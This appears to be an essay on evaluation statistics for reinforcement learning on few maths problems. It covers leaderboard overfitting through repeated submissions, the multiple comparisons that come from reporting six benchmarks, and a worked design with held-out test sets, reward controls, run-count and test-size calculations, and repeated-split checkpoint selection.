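Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new model's results only if they clearly improve the best score under *some* permitted weighting, and adds noise to the results it keeps. If it checked only the weighting the current user requested, it would discard model C, which a later user might need. It limits how much the leaderboard reveals, but still needs a lot of data when the frontier capacity is large.

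### Attacks on four leaderboards

Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four collections of language-model tests. Their attacker takes two existing models with different strengths and submits thousands of random rules for choosing which model answers each question. It then combines the promising rules into a final rule by majority vote, without training any model.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With *average* feedback, the attacker sees a score only when a rule sets a new record on the overall average. With *Pareto* feedback, it sees a rule's score on every task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on one. A false winner is a final rule that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Each pair of figures below gives the result for Pareto feedback first.

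| Leaderboard | Tasks | Reused questions | Random rules revealed | Score gap (points) | False winners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93 / 56 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88 / 76 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99 / 1 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100 / 61 |

The number of revealed rules is an average over 250 trials. The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions during the attack. One trial in ten exceeded the gap shown. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. No final rule ranked first on the held-out questions.

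Pareto feedback revealed hundreds or thousands of rules, while average feedback revealed about two on three of the leaderboards and almost none on HELM Lite. Average feedback still produced a false winner in three trials out of four on LiveBench, with only 204 reused questions. The best of 2,000 random rules scores well by chance, and the attacker needs little more than that to take first place.

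On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of at least half a point reduced the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% under average feedback, but only from 93% to 67% under Pareto feedback. Larger minimum improvements reduced the rate further, though they can also hide real progress.

### Six maths benchmarks in one paper

Papers on few-problem training often report six benchmarks, and three of the attacked leaderboards have about six tasks each. With that many scores, chance can easily produce something to report. Suppose a researcher scores 20 equally good checkpoints one after another, and their scores differ only through independent luck, with no ties. If the researcher tracks a single average, about 3.6 checkpoints will set a new record when scored, counting the first. If the researcher tracks six benchmarks separately, then for about 18 of the 20, no single earlier checkpoint will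 have scored higher on all six.

Those 18 give a researcher many reasons to keep going in a particular direction, although they are not 18 claims of success and the chance errors in real checkpoints' scores are largely correlated. For example, a researcher might combine a change to the recipe that seems to help on the AIME with another that seems to help on Minerva Math. If both effects were luck, the combined recipe has begun to overfit the two benchmarks.

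The theorem doesn't establish that this happens in RL papers, because it describes how the data requirement grows in the worst case, where an analyst can submit models with almost any pattern of strengths. In Allouah and Duchi's simulation, the attack needed 36 criteria to make use of all 4,095 random predictors, and it was weaker with fewer criteria. Scores on maths benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer ways for a model to be best. A researcher who commits to one average of the six benchmarks and ignores the separate scores is in the single-criterion case, with more questions than any one exam provides.

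When Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints separately for MATH-500 and AIME 2024, they had more opportunities to select a lucky score than if they had chosen one checkpoint by its average score. Published papers rarely record which scores prompted which changes, so readers usually can't count these opportunities.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons led to later models, then test whether the gains persist on fresh questions. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies can't settle this because they mostly examined progress on one score at a time.

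## A worked design for measuring a real gain

Suppose a research group wants to know whether reinforcement learning on 16 problems improves a base model with 1.5 billion parameters at competition mathematics. Because the group is just starting, it can fix most of its choices in advance and log the rest. Several inputs in this example, such as the spread between training runs, are illustrative, and a real group would need to replace them with its own measurements.

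### The quantity to estimate

A paper usually reports the score of one finished model. Someone who wants to use the method has to repeat all of it: pick 16 problems, train, and choose a checkpoint. The useful number is the score they should expect on new problems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this target for prompt search, and the definition carries over to training:

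$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}},\,\hat a(D,U))\big]$$

Here $D$ is the data the group uses to make its choices, $U$ is the randomness in training, and $\hat a(D,U)$ is the final model. The function $\mu$ gives that model's chance of solving a problem, and $W^{\text{new}}$ is a problem not used in the experiment. The average covers other development data, seeds and problems.

The best run can score far above this average. In the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, the best run scored 80% and the average was about 18%. A group may instead define its procedure as "train 16 times and keep the model with the best validation score". This procedure is legitimate and may have a much higher expected score, but each repetition requires 16 runs, and a competing method should get 16 runs as well.

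To estimate $\theta$, the group has to repeat the whole procedure several times and average the results. For this reason, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning affects whether models disclose their failures, treats the retraining run as the unit of analysis.

### Three sets of problems and a frozen rule

The group needs three sets of problems that don't overlap.

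| Set | Problems | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool | 1,200 | Source of the 16 training problems |
| Validation set | 300 | Choosing prompts, learning rates and checkpoints |
| Test set | 500 | One scoring at the end |

The test problems should be newer than the starting model, or come from a generator, so the model can't have seen them. The group should also either avoid consulting the validation set for hundreds of rounds or limit access to it with a method such as Thresholdout.

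Before the first full run, the group writes down its rules. For example:

1. Draw 16 problems at random from those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. Train for 500 steps and save a checkpoint every 50.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest validation score.
4. Report its pass@1 on the test set, averaged over eight answers per problem.

Any tuning of the learning rate happens in a pilot study on the validation set, with the same number of tries for every arm of the experiment.

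The rules need to name the metric and the decoding settings because changing either can reverse a result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports several examples from experiments on one or a few graphics processors. In a comparison of ways to stabilise training, one method led on validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. A trained 14-billion-parameter model led by 16.7 points when it always picked its most likely token, but trailed by 23.6 points when the test allowed it to think at length first.

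### Labelling problems by difficulty

Rule 1 depends on the starting model's solve rate for each problem, and eight answers give a poor estimate of it. If the true rate is 20%, there is a 17% chance that all eight answers will be wrong and the problem will look unsolvable.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how well such labels reproduce. They took 1,023 competition problems and labelled each one hard if a Qwen model with half a billion parameters solved it at most 10% of the time. To compare two rounds of labelling, they divided the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds by the number labelled hard in at least one.

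| Answers per problem | Predicted agreement between two rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63 |
| 16 | 73 |
| 40 | 81 |
| 128 | 88 |
| 242 | 90 |

The last row is a projection beyond their data. They committed to two of their predictions before collecting the answers. The measured agreement was 85% with 40 answers and 87% with 64, both about three points higher than predicted.

Chakma and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that some hard problems are "unlearnable". Sampling new answers from a single model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement they saw between separately trained models, so different training seeds were not the main cause. The rule for combining labels also had a large effect. The original rule dropped any problem that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, which left 74 of the 292 candidates as unlearnable. Dropping only the problems that earned no reward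 in all five runs left 228.

For the 16-problem experiment, generating 40 answers to each of the 1,200 problems in the pool would produce 48,000 answers. A 500-step run with 1,024 answers per step generates 512,000, so better labels would take less than a tenth as many answers as one run. The group should combine all the answers to each problem into a single estimate. With 128 answers per problem, Chakma and colleagues found 88% agreement when they combined the answers, but 79% when they split them into four blocks of 32 and required the same label from every block.

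Unreliable labels may do little harm to the trained model. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the hard set, one removing more than five times as much usable training signal as the other. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one point, although five runs per version were too few to rule out a difference of that size. The labels do more harm to claims about *which* problems work. The group should therefore repeat the labelling and draw a new set of 16 for every run, so that the measured spread includes the random variation from both steps.

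### Controls

A higher score than the starting model's is compatible with several explanations, and each control removes one of them.

| Control | Reward | What subtracting its score removes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with a good prompt | None | Gains that prompting alone can produce |
| Format reward | 1 for any readable final answer | Learning to finish and box an answer |
| Random reward | Coin toss | Side effects of the algorithm and of practice on the model's own answers |
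| 16 problems from the whole pool | Correct answers | Everything except the benefit of the difficulty rule |

The group should use the validation set to choose the starting model's prompt from perhaps ten candidates, some with worked examples. Tu and colleagues recommend giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy against that number, because researchers sometimes allow the trained model more attempts. They also recommend recording how often each model gives no answer. In their comparison on factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and the reinforcement-trained R1 left 81, so part of a gain can come from attempting more questions.

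A random-reward control can strengthen a positive result as well as undermine one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, first taught models to reason in Greek by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to repair the side effects. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while it stayed flat in a run with random rewards. They had registered their targets before training, so they also had to report that a 9.1-point improvement on another measure fell short of its target.

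The same study shows why a selection rule needs a random comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored their training examples for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking, and kept the 15,607 with the highest scores. They predicted that these examples would beat a random set of the same size by more than two points. Training on the selected examples gave 69.5%, and training on the random ones gave 69.0%. This was imitation training with thousands of examples, so selection could matter more when there are only 16.

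The group should claim that the correct answers taught the model something only if the trained models beat each of the first three controls. Because all three comparisons must succeed, each can use the usual 5% significance level without correction for multiple comparisons. If a single success were enough, the chance of a false claim could approach 15%.

### How many training runs

Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the group wants to detect a true difference of $D$ points between two arms. The number of runs it needs in each arm is approximately

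$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,s^2}{D^2}$$

With $z_\alpha=1.96$, two equally good arms will appear to differ about once in 20 experiments. With $z_\beta=0.84$, the experiment has 80% power, so it will detect a true difference of $D$ four times out of five. If $s$ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98.

Verma uses the same formula with $s=5$ and concludes that most small gains reported from reinforcement learning wouldn't pass that test. But measured values of $s$ vary too much for one value to suit every experiment.

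| Experiment | $s$ (points) | Runs per arm for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7B model | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Five subjects, 4B model, typical | 1 to 3 | 4 to 35 |
| Greek reasoning, imitation training | 4.4 | 76 |
| Maths, 4B model, largest | 5.6 | 124 |
| Programming, 4B model, largest | 6.9 | 186 |
| Random rewards, arithmetic, 7B model | 21 | about 1,700 |

The first row comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which also found a spread below 0.5 points for a 32B model. The rows for the 4B model come from *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models. The Greek figure is from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, and the last row follows from the 16 runs by Mao and colleagues. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) found a spread of about 0.3 points on visual sudoku puzzles, even smaller than in the programming study. None of these studies trained on 16 problems.

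Every value in the table except the last row's comes from only three runs, too few to estimate a spread well. For example, the three Greek models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. Detecting a 5-point gain would take four runs per arm at the low end of that interval and about 480 at the high end.

The formula requires the variation between independent training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between repeated tests of one model, instead.

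The number of runs needed also depends on the comparison. The starting model requires no training, so comparing against it takes half as many runs, about eight for a 5-point gain. Comparing against a random-reward arm may take far more. If that arm's spread were 21 points and the main arm's were 5, detecting a 5-point difference would take almost 150 runs per arm. Comparing selected problems with random ones also takes many runs, because the likely difference is small. At $s=5$, it would take 74 runs per arm to reliably detect the 2.3-point gap that Wang and colleagues found between 16 top-ranked problems and 16 random ones.

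Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third and the required runs from 56 to about seven. But using the 4-bit format changes the procedure being tested. Verma once concluded from a single seed that the format did not reduce accuracy, but later retracted the claim.

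### How many test problems

The test set sets its own limit. When two models answer the same problems, the group can subtract their results problem by problem, which gives +1, 0 or −1 each time. If these differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, a test with $N$ problems can reliably detect a gain of about

$$D=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma_d}{\sqrt N}$$

Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 0.4, as it would be if the two models disagreed on 16% of the problems, about equally in each direction. A test with 30 problems can then detect only gains of about 20 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 500 problems, and detecting a 2-point gain takes more than 3,000.

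Wang measured these differences for many model pairs and found that, on tests with one answer per problem, $\sigma_d^2$ is roughly the accuracy times one minus the accuracy. An assumed $\sigma_d$ of 0.4 therefore fits models that score near 20% or 80%. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 660 problems at 30% accuracy and about 785 at 50%.

Sampling more answers per problem considerably reduces the number of problems needed. At the ratio Wang found on MATH-500, where the choice of problems causes at most about a fifth of the variance, eight answers per problem would cut the number needed from 500 to about 150. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The smallest difference that can be established by comparing two models' overall scores is about 11 points. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging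 many answers per task lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The full experiment has both kinds of uncertainty at once. With $R$ runs in each arm, the squared standard error of the difference between the arms is approximately

$$\frac{2s^2}{R}+\frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between the two arms' average solve rates. Averaging over many runs removes most of the decoding noise, so $\tau$ is smaller than $\sigma_d$. Wang's ratio suggests about 18 points.

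| Runs per arm | Test problems | Smallest gain the experiment can reliably detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 500 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 500 | 5.0 |

An evaluation with 30 problems can't establish a gain of less than about nine points on problems of this kind, even with unlimited training runs. With 500 problems, the number of training runs becomes the main constraint.

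### Choosing and scoring with one pool

Good new problems are scarce, so a group may not want to reserve some permanently for choosing a checkpoint. SIREN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses one pool of problems for both choosing and scoring, but never scores a choice on the problems used to make it. They built it to choose among prompts, but in reinforcement learning it could choose among a run's saved checkpoints.

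1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of problems that the search never used.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves.
4. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores $s_k$ into weights with the softmax formula, $q_k=e^{s_k/T}/\sum_j e^{s_j/T}$.
5. Score the candidates on the second half and take the average with those weights.
6. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
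7. Estimate the error with a bootstrap. For each problem, calculate how much it moved the final estimate, both by grading candidates and by shifting the weights. Multiply these contributions by random numbers from a bell curve, add them up, and repeat 2,000 times to see how much the total varies.

The bootstrap takes little compute because it doesn't repeat the search. The weights in step 4 change smoothly because the mathematics no longer holds when two candidates are so nearly tied that a single problem can change the winner. In a simulation of near ties, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, compared with at least 93.7% of the time with softmax weights.

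Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 11 models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. They compared it with the usual practice of reporting the winner's score on the whole pool. The first two columns show how many points each approach's result was from a common reference value. The last two show how often each approach was right about whether the tuned prompts beat the default prompt.

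| Questions and search method | Winner's error | SIREN's error | Winner correct | SIREN correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

These results overstate SIREN's advantage, because the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. The main experiments set $T$ to 1 and measure scores from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scores 40% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. SIREN therefore reports close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is lower than the best candidate's score. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with its own target, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and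 both methods gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases.

The winner's score can still be badly inflated when candidates are equally good. In a simulation with 50 such candidates and 500 problems, it was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. The result for ordinary repeated splits, with the top scorer chosen each time, may be the most useful for a group choosing among checkpoints. A single split had an average error of 1.28 points relative to the quantity this method estimates, and averaging ten splits reduced the error to 0.56.

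SIREN requires a pool that the search hasn't used, so it doesn't work on a benchmark that has already guided the tuning. It also describes one finished search and doesn't show what another training seed would produce. Zhang and colleagues reran one prompt search with fresh data and seeds, and the average result was close to the value of SIREN's rule for the original search. But the 95% interval for the gap ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the two agree to within a point.

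### Starting with fourteen training runs

The full design has four trained arms. With 20 runs in each, it takes 80 runs, which is more than many groups can afford.

Before any training, the group should run the starting model through the same test script that it will use for the trained models, with a good prompt and a token limit high enough for the model to finish its answers. For LIMR and DeepScaleR, a better measurement of the starting model removed about half of the published gain.

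The next step is to repeat the main training run with new seeds before trying any variations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this only after several weeks in which they built five more training sets to fix what they thought was a data problem. Changing only the seed moved the score by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

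If the group can do 14 runs, it could train seven with correct answers and seven with the format reward, drawing a new set of 16 problems for each pair of runs. With $s=5$ and 500 test problems, this would reliably detect a difference of a little over eight points, after allowing for the small number of runs. That is just enough to detect the 8.6-point advantage of one-example training over the format reward on MATH-500. If $s$ turns out to be 1, the same 14 runs could detect a difference of about two and a half points, and the test set would then be the main constraint. With $s=5$ and no visible difference between the arms, the 95% interval would still be about ±6 points, so the group could rule out a 10-point benefit from the correct answers but not a 3-point one.
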